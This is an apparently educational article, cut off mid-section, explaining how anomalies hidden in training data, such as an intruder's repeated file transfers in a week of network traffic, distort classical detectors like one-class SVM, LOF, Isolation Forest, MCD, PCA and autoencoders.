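# Novelty detection and outlier detection when the training data contain anomalies

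## What novelty detection and outlier detection assume about their training data

Anomaly detection finds observations that depart from some notion of normal behaviour, such as a fraudulent card payment, a worn bearing or a break-in on a computer network. Anomalies are rare and take many forms, so most methods learn only what normal behaviour looks like and flag whatever deviates from it.

Suppose a company's security team records a week of network traffic, treats it as a sample of ordinary activity and fits a detector to it. During that week, an intruder is already copying files to an outside server every night, and nobody labels those transfers in the recording. Once the detector is in use, the intruder's traffic resembles some of the training data.

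This case is plausible. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response arm Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), gives the median time an intruder stayed undetected as 14 days for investigations in 2025, up from 11, and 122 days for cyber espionage. A one-week recording could therefore be made entirely while an intruder is present. The report advises defenders to flag deviations from established baselines, which is good advice as long as the baseline was recorded before the intruder got in.

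### Definitions, and who disagrees with them

*Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the documentation for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, distinguishes the two tasks by whether the training data contains outliers, meaning observations far from the others. In novelty detection, the training data is "not polluted by outliers", and the goal is to determine whether a new observation is an outlier. In outlier detection, the training data does contain outliers, and the method tries to fit the regions where the data is most concentrated while ignoring the rest.

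By these definitions, the company tried to do novelty detection with data suitable only for outlier detection. The software raises no error because the same fitting command accepts either kind of data. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) is a popular method that draws a boundary around its training points. An older edition of scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* described it as, strictly speaking, a novelty-detection method, because it may fit any outliers in its training set. The current edition describes it as usable for outlier detection if the user tunes it carefully.

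Other authors use the words differently. Khan and Madden (2014), in *One-class classification*, treat "outlier detection" and "novelty detection" as names used in different applications for the same problem, learning a class from examples of that class alone. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties, using cats as an example. If cats are the normal class, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different source, a rare breed of cat is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because they consider the methods for finding all three essentially the same.

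Elsewhere, "novelty" implies something worth learning. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, note that novel patterns, such as a new topic in a news group, typically become part of the normal model once detected. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give "novel class detection" as another name for the task. In network security, Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, use "anomaly detection" where the training set may hold abnormal data, "novelty detection" where it holds only normal data, and "outlier detection" for a cleaning step before training. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "novelty detection" in a title whether the training data were clean. For questions about contamination, scikit-learn's usage is the most convenient because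 it separates novelty detection from outlier detection by whether the training data are contaminated. An anomaly is then any point from a source other than the normal class, whether it appears in training or afterwards.

The term "semi-supervised" is even more confusing because it has two meanings. In most of machine learning, it describes training on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Chandola and colleagues use it for training on only normal points, where the data are half labelled in the sense that every point has the label "normal" and the other class has no examples. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) uses the term the same way, and scikit-learn gives "semi-supervised anomaly detection" as another name for novelty detection.

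Some researchers use "semi-supervised" in its ordinary sense of learning from both labelled and unlabelled data. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) note both uses of the term in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* and adopt the wider one. Their training data combine a large unlabelled set, mostly normal but possibly contaminated, with a small number of points that an expert has verified as normal or anomalous. In *AnoOnly* (2023), only a few anomalies are labelled, and training treats every unlabelled point as normal because most of them are. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, use labelled normal examples and an unlabelled sample that may be contaminated. Papers that use the term "semi-supervised" can therefore differ on whether the training data contain anomalies.

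Ruff and colleagues call the normal-only usage "confusing terminology", and they also object that training sets labelled entirely and confidently as normal are rare in practice. People usually have unlabelled data and believe that most of it is normal, which for modelling purposes is the unsupervised setting. Chandola and colleagues had already noted that many normal-only techniques can work in this setting by training on a sample of the unlabelled data, if the sample contains very few anomalies and the model is robust to them. The company in the example relied on both conditions without checking either.

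### The mixture model

The standard description of a contaminated training set is a mixture of two distributions. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, take it from the statistician Peter Huber's work on robust estimation:

p(x) = (1 − ε) · p⁺(x) + ε · p⁻(x)

Here p⁺ is the density of the normal class, p⁻ the density of the anomalies, and ε the contamination rate, the share of training points that are anomalies. A novelty detector should flag a point x where p⁺(x) is low, but its training data come from the mixture p. The densities p and p⁺ are equal when ε is zero, and contamination causes problems by making them differ.

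If the company's recording holds 10,000 network flows (each the summary record of one connection between two machines) and ε = 2%, then 9,800 flows are ordinary business and 200 belong to the intruder. But the 2% is an average over the whole data set. Around any particular point x, the share of anomalies is ε · p⁻(x) / p(x), which can be anything from zero to one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. The space of possible flows is divided into 10,000 equal cells, and the normal flows are spread evenly over 500 of them, about 20 per cell. If the 200 anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space, each cell receives 0.02 of them on average. The normal region is then roughly a thousand times denser than its surroundings, and almost any method will find the stray points. If the 200 anomalies are instead the nightly file transfers, which are nearly alike, they might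 fall in just four cells outside the normal region. Each of those cells then holds 50 flows, two and a half times as many as a normal cell. The contamination rate is the same, but a method that looks for sparse regions would rate the file transfers as more normal than the legitimate flows.

Outlier detection assumes that anomalies are few and scattered. Authors state the first assumption more often. *Stochastic Voronoi Ensembles for Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes its data as an unknown mixture with a normal majority and an anomalous minority. Durani, Leiber and colleagues based ADERH, a detector built from random pairs of spheres, on the observations that anomalies are comparatively rare and typically deviate more strongly than normal points. Chandola and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods produce many false alarms if normal points are not far more frequent than anomalies.

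According to scikit-learn's documentation, anomalies in outlier detection "cannot form a dense cluster", because the available methods assume that anomalies lie in low-density regions. In novelty detection they can form a dense cluster, provided it lies where the training data are sparse. A detector trained a month before the break-in could easily catch the nightly transfers, however alike they are, but one trained during the break-in would have the cluster in its training data. Ruff and colleagues add that some well-known methods, including the one-class SVM, implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space. This is the counterpart of the "concentration assumption" that normal data occupy a small part of that space.

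How far real contamination satisfies these assumptions depends on where it comes from. Someone who inspects the data to remove anomalies may overlook some or mark them as normal. Patra and Ben Taieb give the example of an industrial maintenance data set that already includes unnoticed defects. Equipment faults are another source. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration errors and telemetry glitches, and Ruff and colleagues describe a machine that was already deteriorating while engineers collected the "healthy" measurements. Contamination can also come from attacks in progress, as at the company. Finally, an adversary may poison the data by planting points in the training set to distort what the detector accepts, and can do so more than once if the detector keeps learning after deployment.

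At the same ε, some of these sources are more dangerous than others. A random glitch tends to produce an isolated point, which outlier detection can handle. But a deteriorating machine produces thousands of similar readings, an automated attack can be just as repetitive, and a poisoner can choose where to place the points. Masakuna and colleagues note that malicious and normal behaviour often look very similar in operational data, which makes separating them by hand exceptionally difficult.

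In most deployments, nobody knows how large ε is. Patra and Ben Taieb report that studies of contamination typically test rates from 0% to 20%. They also cite the 2022 paper by Han and colleagues that introduced ADBench, a benchmark collection for anomaly detection. Of 57 data sets, nearly 70% had fewer than 10% anomalies, with a median of 5%. Because these data sets are labelled, the figures are a better guide to what researchers test than to how many anomalies an unlabelled log contains. The mixture model also treats the training points as independent draws. If the company's flows were independent, a 2% rate would almost always give between 160 and 240 anomalies in 10,000. But intrusions come in bursts, so one week may contain none and the next a thousand, and a rate measured on one recording is a poor guide to the rate in the next.

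### Scores, thresholds and measures

Most detectors give each point an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual points, and flag the points that score above a threshold. An analyst can also skip the threshold and review the points in order, starting with the highest score. In scikit-learn, the user controls the threshold through a parameter called "contamination", which is in effect a guess at ε. Anomalies in the training data can therefore do harm by distorting the ranking of the points or by putting the threshold in the wrong place.

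A model can also be used either transductively or inductively. In transductive use, it scores the same points it was fitted on, as when the company searches last week's recording for signs of a break-in. In inductive use, it scores new points, such as next Monday's traffic. Yang and colleagues class outlier detection as transductive because all the observations are available at the outset and there is no separate test set.

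The difference affects how the local outlier factor (LOF) is used. LOF compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. By default, scikit-learn's version scores only the points it was trained on. To score new data, a user must switch it to novelty mode. In that mode, according to scikit-learn's documentation, running the prediction command on the training points gives wrong results. This is because each training point would count as one of its own neighbours.

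To illustrate the usual measures, suppose the company tests a detector on another 10,000 flows, again including 200 attacks, but this time with correct labels. The detector raises 250 alarms, 150 for attacks and 100 for ordinary traffic.

- The false positive rate is the share of normal points that trigger an alarm: 100 of 9,800, or about 1%.
- The false negative rate is the share of anomalies that the detector misses: 50 of 200, or 25%.
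- F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct (60%), with recall, the share of anomalies caught (75%). It is their harmonic mean, here 0.67.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal point. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random scores give roughly the share of anomalies in the test set, here 0.02.

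AUROC and AUPRC measure only the ranking, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if its threshold is badly misplaced. F1 and the error rates depend on the threshold. Yang and colleagues point out that AUPRC has two variants, with either the anomalies or the normal points as the positive class. With normal points as positives, random scores on the company's test set would get an AUPRC of about 0.98, so a value that high would not show that a detector works.

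The company could compute all five figures only because its test set was labeled. Khan and Madden observe that with normal data alone, one can estimate how often a detector rejects normal points, but estimating how often it accepts anomalies requires at least some known anomalies. The security team knows of none in its week of traffic. It can count the alarms on its own recording, but a low count could be falsely reassuring, because the team would count any of the intruder's 200 flows that raised no alarm as ordinary traffic correctly accepted.

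## How anomalies in the training set shift boundary, neighbour and tree detectors

The effect of the intruder's 200 flows on a detector depends on how it uses its training points. Some methods draw a boundary around the points, some measure distances to them, some split the space between them at random, and some fit an ellipse to the tightest part of the data. One stray flow and 50 nearly identical ones can affect the same method very differently. For nearest-neighbour methods, the number of similar anomalies matters far more than the contamination rate.

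### One-class SVM and support vector data description

*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf et al., 2001) describes a one-class SVM, which looks for a function that is positive on the region where most of the data lie and negative elsewhere. A map Φ takes each training point xᵢ into a feature space, where a flat boundary corresponds to a curved one around the original data. The method needs only a kernel k(x, x′), the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′), which measures similarity, so it does not have to compute Φ itself. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 when two points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

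Given n training points, the method solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) · Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A point x is inside the boundary if w·Φ(x) ≥ ρ. The slack ξᵢ measures how far training point i falls outside it, and the user chooses ν, between 0 and 1, to set how heavily slack is penalised. A small ν penalises slack heavily, so the boundary stretches to take in nearly every training point. Increasing ν lets the method leave more points outside, but never more than a share ν of the training set.

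The dual form of the problem gives each training point a weight αᵢ, and the fitted function is f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ. The weights obey two constraints:

0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ αᵢ = 1

A training set of n points with contamination rate ε contains εn anomalies. Each anomaly has a weight of at most 1/(νn), so together they carry at most εn · 1/(νn) = ε/ν of the total weight.

With 10,000 training points and ε = 5%, there are 500 anomalies. At ν = 0.2, each point's weight is at most 1/2,000, so the anomalies carry at most a quarter of the total weight. At ν = 0.01, the cap is 1/100 and the bound is 500 × 1/100 = 5. Because the weights sum to 1, this bound excludes nothing, and the anomalies could in principle carry all the weight.

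The anomalies' combined weight often reaches the bound. A one-class SVM gives zero weight to training points well inside the boundary and the maximum weight to points outside it. If every anomaly falls outside, as it should, together they carry exactly ε/ν of the total weight. The boundary therefore depends partly on the anomalies even when the SVM rejects all of them.

Limiting the weight also doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag the anomalies. In the previous section's invented example, the 9,800 normal flows fill 500 small cells evenly, and the 200 file transfers fall in four other cells, 50 to a cell. Suppose the kernel is so narrow that two flows count as similar (k = 1) if they share a cell and unrelated (k = 0) otherwise. The sum in f(x) is then the total weight of the cell containing x, and the optimisation spreads the weight over the occupied cells as evenly as the cap allows.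 An even split gives each of the 504 cells about 0.002. The 50 flows in an attack cell can carry up to 0.005/ν, which is more than 0.002 for every permitted ν. The attack cells therefore score the same as the normal cells, and the detector accepts the file transfers whatever ν the user picks.

If each of the 200 anomalies instead has its own cell, whether the detector accepts them depends on ν. At ν = 0.2, each anomaly can have a weight of at most 0.0005, while a normal cell gets about 0.0018, so the anomalies stay outside the boundary. At ν = 0.01, the cap rises to 0.01, the weight spreads evenly over all 700 cells, and the detector accepts every anomaly.

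A wider kernel would help detect the file transfers. If all normal flows counted as similar to one another, and so did all transfers, but the two groups remained unrelated, the transfers could score at most ε/ν = 0.1 at ν = 0.2, compared with 0.9 for normal flows. But a wide kernel produces a coarse boundary, and according to scikit-learn's documentation, there is no exact formula for choosing the width. The documentation also describes ν as the probability that a new, regular observation falls outside the boundary, so ν = 0.2 could cause false alarms on one normal flow in five unless the user sets the alarm level separately.

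Support vector data description (SVDD) fits a sphere in feature space instead of a flat boundary. It minimises R² + (1/(νn)) · Σ ξᵢ, where R is the radius and ξᵢ is now the amount by which the squared distance of point i from the centre exceeds R². Its dual weights αᵢ obey the same two constraints, and the centre is the weighted average Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ), so the anomalies carry at most ε/ν of the weight in that average. With a Gaussian kernel, SVDD and the one-class SVM give the same boundary.

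Hussein and Anwar (2025), in *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, list sensitivity to parameters as a persistent weakness of both methods, and contamination makes the tuning harder. They describe a scheme by Pan and co-workers that fits SVDD on one part of the training data and favours parameters that leave few points of the other part outside the sphere. If both parts contain copies of an attack, the search favours parameters that place the attack inside the sphere. Another variant in their review gives more weight to points in dense regions. That should help against scattered anomalies but not against 50 near-copies of a file transfer, because they form a dense region themselves.

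### Deep SVDD

In kernel SVDD, Φ is fixed and fitting only moves the sphere. Deep SVDD replaces Φ with a neural network f and trains it to map the data towards a centre c. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the loss for a point x as ‖f(x) − c‖², the squared distance between f(x) and c. After training, this distance is the anomaly score.

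This basic version has no ν and no cap. Training pulls every point, including the anomalies, towards the centre c, and because the loss uses squared distance, it pulls harder on points that are farther away. Suppose that early in training the outputs for the 200 anomalies lie ten times as far from c as those for the 9,800 normal flows. The anomalies then contribute 200 · 100 = 20,000 units of loss and the normal flows 9,800, so 2% of the data produces about two thirds of the loss.

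The network can reduce this loss by adjusting its map until the anomalies also land near the centre, and they then score as normal. Qiu and colleagues use the term "blind" training for training on contaminated data as if it were clean. People who do this hope that ε is low and that the detector shows "inlier priority", meaning that training fits the normal majority first and best. The hope is more reasonable when the anomalies are unrelated, because a network has to learn 200 separate exceptions to bring 200 unrelated glitches to the centre, but can move 200 nearly identical transfers there with one adjustment.

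### Nearest-neighbour distance and LOF

Nearest-neighbour detectors involve almost no fitting. They store the training set and compare each point with the stored points around it. The simplest, usually called kNN, uses the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour as the anomaly score (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2022, *ARES*). A lone anomaly in the training set does little harm, because it reduces the scores of points very close to it only if k is 1. With a larger k, the k-th neighbour is further away.

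Several similar anomalies are another matter. Take k = 5 and suppose the training set contains six near-copies of one attack flow. Each copy has the other five right beside it, so the distance to its fifth neighbour is tiny and it scores as very normal. A seventh copy that arrives after deployment also finds five close neighbours, and it passes too. (Five stored copies would already hide a new one. It takes six for the copies to hide one another.)

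This is masking by count. The rest of the training set doesn't enter the calculation, so collecting more normal data doesn't help. Six copies hide the seventh equally well whether they are 0.06% of 10,000 flows or 0.0006% of a million. The contamination rate ε is therefore the wrong quantity to watch for these detectors. A longer recording can make the masking worse. If a repeated attack makes up 0.04% of the traffic, 10,000 flows contain about four copies, too few to hide a fifth at k = 5, but a million flows contain about 400.

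Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, define their local outlier factor in three steps:

- The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}, where k-distance(o) is the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour.
- The local reachability density of p is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours.
- The LOF of p is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of p.

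Points deep inside a cluster have an LOF close to 1, and isolated points near a dense cluster have a much higher one. Because LOF is a ratio, it can handle normal data with both dense and sparse regions, but it doesn't prevent masking. Seven near-identical anomalies each have six equally dense neighbours, so at k = 5 their LOF is about 1. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) tested artificial data whose anomalies form a single tight cluster. LOF's performance collapsed once the cluster grew larger than k, and kNN had an AUROC of 0.002, an almost perfectly reversed ranking.

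Exact duplicates cause an extra problem. If a point has at least k duplicates, all its reachability distances are zero and its density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues assume no duplicates, but suggest handling them by requiring the k neighbours to lie at k different positions. A thousand identical packets would then count as one neighbour, but copies that differ by a few bytes or milliseconds would still count separately.

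The obvious defence is a larger k. Breunig and colleagues illustrate its effect with a data set of three clusters, with 10, 35 and 500 points. The points in the smallest cluster are strong outliers while k is between 10 and 35. From k = 36, the neighbourhoods of the 35-point cluster begin to include points from the 10-point cluster, and the two behave much like a single cluster of 45. At k = 45, their neighbourhoods reach the big cluster, and the points in both small clusters start to become outliers relative to it, while the points in the big cluster never become outliers. To flag groups of up to m similar anomalies, a user therefore needs k of at least m. For the 50 transfers in one cell, a detector that scores new flows needs k of at least 51.

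A large k can make rare legitimate behaviour look anomalous. A quarterly backup might leave 30 similar flows in the recording, and with k = 51 they look as isolated as 30 flows from an attack. Breunig and colleagues say the application determines whether to treat their group of 35 as a cluster or as outliers. A large k also averages over a wide neighbourhood, which can blur the local differences in density that LOF is meant to detect.

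A user can't avoid the problem by choosing a very small k either, because the scores become erratic. Breunig and colleagues recommend at least 10, since below that some points can look like outliers even in uniformly spread data. They also propose computing LOF over a range of k and ranking each point by its maximum score, so that a group stands out if any k in the range exposes it. The user still has to choose the top of the range, which amounts to guessing the size of the largest group of anomalies. The scikit-learn documentation notes that this size is generally unknown. It suggests k = 20, and a higher value, such as 35, when more than 10% of the points are outliers. Because that advice is based on the proportion of outliers rather than their number, it only works if the size of the data set stays roughly the same.

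### Isolation Forest

The 2008 paper *Isolation Forest* contrasts detectors that first build a profile of normal points with its own method, which finds points that are easy to separate from the rest. To build each tree, the method draws a random subsample of the training data, 256 points by default. It picks a random feature and a random split value between that feature's smallest and largest values, then divides the points in two. It repeats this within each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. A point far from the others tends to need fewer splits to isolate than a point in a dense region.

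A forest usually has 100 trees. If E[h(x)] is the average number of splits on the path to x, the anomaly score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(ψ))

where ψ is the size of the subsample and c(ψ) is the typical path length for that many points, about 10.2 for 256. A point with a typical path scores 0.5, and a point that three splits isolate scores about 0.82.

Near-copies raise each other's path lengths because the tree has to separate them from one another after separating them from everything else. A standard estimate of the extra splits for m copies is c(m), from the same formula. The number of copies in a tree depends on the anomaly rate ε, not on the length of the recording. A subsample of 256 includes about 2.6 anomalies at ε = 1% and about 5 at ε = 2%.

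Suppose all 200 of the company's anomalies are near-copies and three splits separate them from normal traffic. In a tree that contains five of them, the extra path is about 2.6 splits, and they score about 0.69. If each tree used all 10,000 flows, it would contain all 200, the extra path would be about 9.8 splits, and the score would fall to about 0.60. Subsampling therefore keeps their score further from the typical 0.5. In *Isolation-based anomaly detection*, Liu, Ting and Zhou give this as a reason for subsampling, along with speed. They also use it to reduce swamping, the opposite error, in which the detector flags normal points.

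*PIDForest* (Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, 2019) reports a test of Isolation Forest on 970 random points and 30 identical anomalies. Isolation Forest caught the anomalies when the subsamples were small, but they became hard to isolate as the subsamples grew. The paper's own method also builds trees, but it scores a region by its volume divided by the number of points in it. Thirty identical points in a large, otherwise empty region still get a high score because the method doesn't have to separate them from one another.

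Small subsamples also describe normal behaviour less completely. Szalai and Horváth's detector builds its trees from distances instead of random splits, but one version uses the same kind of subsampling. On a mammography data set with many identical or nearly identical anomalies, its AUROC was 0.914 with four points per tree, 0.859 with 256, and 0.836 with a single tree on all the data. On satellite data the order was reversed, with corresponding values of 0.611, 0.677 and 0.692. A user needs labels or some knowledge of the anomalies to tell which case applies.

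Subsampling also becomes less effective as ε rises. At ε = 10%, a tree contains about 26 anomalies. If they are all near-copies, the same calculation gives a score of about 0.56, hardly above a typical point's. In *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests*, Cortes (2021) found that clustered outliers are easier to identify when the method chooses features or split values non-uniformly, instead of uniformly as in the original isolation forest.

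### Minimum covariance determinant

An older statistical approach describes the normal class by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and measures how far a point lies from the centre relative to the spread of the data in each direction:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Outliers in the training data pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the covariance, which shrinks their own distances. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017) illustrate this in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* with 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. Distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance flag none of the wines, but seven clearly stand out in a robust analysis.

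The robust analysis uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). MCD searches all subsets of h training points, with h between half and all of them, for the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning the one that fills the smallest ellipsoid. It computes the mean and covariance from those h points and ignores the rest. In scikit-learn this is the "elliptic envelope".

Checking every subset is feasible only for tiny data sets, so the FastMCD algorithm starts from small random samples. From each, it computes a mean and covariance, keeps the h points closest to that mean, and repeats the process with those points. The determinant of the covariance never increases from one step to the next, but a start can still lead to a poor solution, so the algorithm tries many and keeps the best. Small samples are more likely to be free of anomalies. With ten variables, a starting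 sample needs 11 points, and at ε = 20% about one in twelve such samples contains no anomalies, while a random sample of half the data would almost always contain some.

The breakdown value of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to make the estimate useless. Replacing one point is enough to send an ordinary mean to infinity. For MCD on p variables, the breakdown value is min(n − h + 1, h − p)/n, if no more than p points lie on any one flat surface (in two dimensions, a line). With 10,000 flows and h = 7,500, an adversary would need to replace 2,501 flows. The breakdown value is highest, at about 50%, when h is just over half the data. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) notes that no estimator can exceed 50% if its results rotate and rescale with the variables.

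Below the breakdown value, the estimate stays finite but can still be badly wrong. Suppose 30% of the training points are identical anomalies, the normal class is Gaussian in ten dimensions, and h is half the data. A subset with all the anomalies and the most central normal points can have a smaller covariance determinant than any subset of normal points alone, even if the anomalies are 100 standard deviations away. The identical points increase the subset's spread along the line between them and the normal data, but reduce it in the other nine directions. At ε = 2%, a distant cluster makes up too little of the subset to lower the determinant in this way.

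Leaving out much of the data also makes MCD's estimates noisier. For two variables and h at half the data, Hubert and colleagues put the efficiency of the variance estimates at 6% of that of the ordinary estimates if the data are clean and Gaussian. A second step that brings back the points near the fitted ellipse raises this to 45.5%. They also recommend more than five training points per variable. MCD assumes that normal data form a single elliptical cloud. If a fifth of the company's legitimate traffic is nightly backups that look nothing like the rest, MCD with h = 7,500 can leave out all the backups and then treat them as anomalies.

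### How far one point or one small group can move each design

The table compares the effects of two kinds of contamination in a training set of 10,000 points: a single point far from all the others, and 50 near-copies of one attack.

| Detector | One distant point | 50 near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Pull grows with distance, without a cap | Fifty such pulls, which one change to the network can satisfy |
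| One-class SVM or SVDD, ν = 0.01 | Up to 1% of the weight | Up to 50% of the weight |
| One-class SVM or SVDD, ν = 0.2 | Up to 0.05% of the weight | Up to 2.5% of the weight |
| Isolation Forest, 100 trees of 256 points | Present in about 2.6 trees | About 1.3 copies in each tree |
| MCD, h = 7,500 | No effect on the centre | Left out of the fit if far from normal data |
| kNN or LOF, k = 20 | Cannot hide a new copy | Hide every new copy |

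The rows are ordered by how far a single training point can move each detector, from the furthest to hardly at all. If they were ordered by the effect of the 50 near-copies, kNN and LOF would move from last to first, because they fail completely in the group's own neighbourhood, although scores elsewhere don't change. The one-class SVM also does worse than the group's share of the weight suggests if its kernel is narrow, because a dense group then needs very little weight to be accepted.

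The company's nightly transfers are contamination of the second kind. MCD would resist them best if ordinary traffic formed one elliptical cloud, but a mixture of email, web browsing and backups is unlikely to form one. Isolation Forest doesn't assume that shape, and at ε = 2% the transfers would still score well above typical traffic if a few random splits could separate the two.

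## How reconstruction-based detectors learn to reproduce anomalies

A reconstruction-based detector compresses each data point to a few numbers, reconstructs the point from them, and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. If the training data are all normal, the model is trained to reconstruct only normal data, so it should reconstruct anomalies poorly. But if the training data include anomalies, such as an intruder's file transfers, the model is trained to reconstruct those too.

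### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest reconstruction-based detector, and the effect of contamination on it can be calculated. PCA finds the directions in which the training data vary most and keeps the top d. To reconstruct a point, it keeps the point's position along those directions and uses the training average along the others. An anomaly therefore has a large reconstruction error if it lies far from the average in a direction where normal data hardly vary.

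PCA takes its directions from the covariance matrix of the training data. Let Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ be the covariance matrices of the normal class and the anomalies, and δ the offset between the anomaly mean and the normal mean. The covariance of the mixture is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ⁺ + εΣ⁻ + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ

The last term adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖² along δ and none in any other direction. Suppose every feature is scaled to a variance of 1, ε = 1%, and the offset is 10 standard deviations of an ordinary feature. The added variance is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99, about as much as an ordinary feature has. An attack twice as far away would add four times as much. *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (2018) describes the same effect, in which outliers pull the subspace towards themselves quadratically and so shrink the distance used to detect them.

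Whether PCA retains the new direction depends on how much normal data vary in the others. Let λ_d be the variance of normal data along the weakest retained direction, and λ_j their variance along the discarded direction in which the attack lies. If the anomalies are identical, their direction replaces the weakest retained one when

ε‖δ‖² > λ_d − λ_j

Suppose each of the company's flows has 40 features and PCA retains 10 directions. Normal flows have a variance of 1.2 along the retained direction with the least variance and 0.3 along each of the 30 discarded directions, so the right-hand side is 0.9. At ε = 1%, PCA retains an attack's direction if the attack's offset is more than about 9.5, which the attack at 10 narrowly exceeds. The threshold falls to 6.7 at ε = 2% and rises to 30 at ε = 0.1%.

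The anomaly score then changes abruptly. With clean training data, the attack at 10 has a squared error of 100, while normal flows average 30 × 0.3 = 9. Once the attack's direction is in the subspace, PCA reconstructs the attack perfectly, so its error falls to zero. The average for normal flows rises to 9.9, because PCA has dropped a direction in which they vary more. The attack now has the lowest anomaly score in the data, and any other point on the same line also gets a low score, including attacks ten times further out that were absent from the training set. In real data, δ rarely lines up with a single discarded direction, and the subspace tilts towards the attack more gradually.

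PCA can also perform well on contaminated training data. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added attack records to normal data from a water-treatment testbed, up to a tenth of the normal total, and PCA's F1 never fell by more than 0.045. The inequality may explain this. Readings from one industrial process are closely related, so normal data may have a variance of only 0.01 in a discarded direction. If λ_d is 1.2 and ε is 10%, an attack can then be 3.4 away from the normal mean, or 34 standard deviations in that direction, without entering the subspace. Such an attack is easy to detect and has little effect on the fit. Attacks of many kinds also spread the variance they add over many directions, whereas the company's nightly transfers are nearly alike and add most of theirs in a few directions.

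### Autoencoders and their capacity

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns the input x into a code z, usually much shorter than x, and the decoder turns z into a copy x̂. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which minimises ‖x − x̂‖² over the training points and then uses the same quantity as the anomaly score. Training on a contaminated set therefore directly lowers the scores of the anomalies in it.

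When the encoder and decoder are linear, a fully trained autoencoder retains the same subspace as PCA, so the inequality above still applies. Bouman and Heskes (2025) recall this old result in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*.

A non-linear autoencoder with enough capacity can learn to reproduce an attack without reconstructing normal data any worse. PCA with ten directions has to give up one of them to represent the attack, but a large network can bend the surface on which its reconstructions lie so that it passes through the attack cluster and still covers the normal data. Masakuna and colleagues accordingly blame the huge number of parameters in deep models for how easily these models memorise anomalies, and *CLEANet* (2025) makes the same point about the largest time-series models.

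A short code doesn't limit capacity by itself. A flexible enough decoder can trace a curve through every training point, so a single number could be enough to identify each point. Some autoencoders hardly compress at all. The one that Ozbek and colleagues tested on individual records had layers of 256, 128 and 64 units for inputs with 44 features.

Shrinking the network isn't a reliable remedy either. A small network learns whatever reduces the total loss most, which may not be normal behaviour. If the intruder's 200 transfers and the 30 flows of the company's quarterly backup all start with equally large errors, the transfers contribute nearly seven times as much to the loss, so a network that can learn only one of the two patterns would learn the intruder's.

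### Which points an autoencoder learns first

Autoencoders are often still useful on contaminated data because they tend to fit the normal majority before the anomalies, a behaviour called inlier priority. *ODIM* (2023) tracked the losses of individual points while training a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic type of autoencoder. The gap between the losses of normal points and anomalies widened early in training, but the model later memorised both.

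The usual explanation is that normal points have more influence on the average gradient, which determines how each training step changes the network's weights. *EntropyStop* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the resulting drop in one point's loss as |g| · cos θ, where g is that point's own gradient and θ is the angle between it and the average. Normal points resemble one another, so their gradients tend to agree and θ is small. Scattered anomalies have gradients in all directions, which largely cancel out. *GradStop* (2024) found that, in an autoencoder trained on one benchmark data set, the anomalies had much larger gradients on average, but the normal points almost entirely determined the early updates.

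The gradients from nearly identical anomalies add up. In a simplified case, the data consist of groups of identical points, each group depends on its own share of the network's weights, and training is plain gradient descent. A group's error then shrinks at a rate proportional to the number of points in it. If the 9,800 normal flows formed one group, their error would shrink 49 times as fast as that of 200 identical transfers, and 9,800 times as fast as that of a single glitch.

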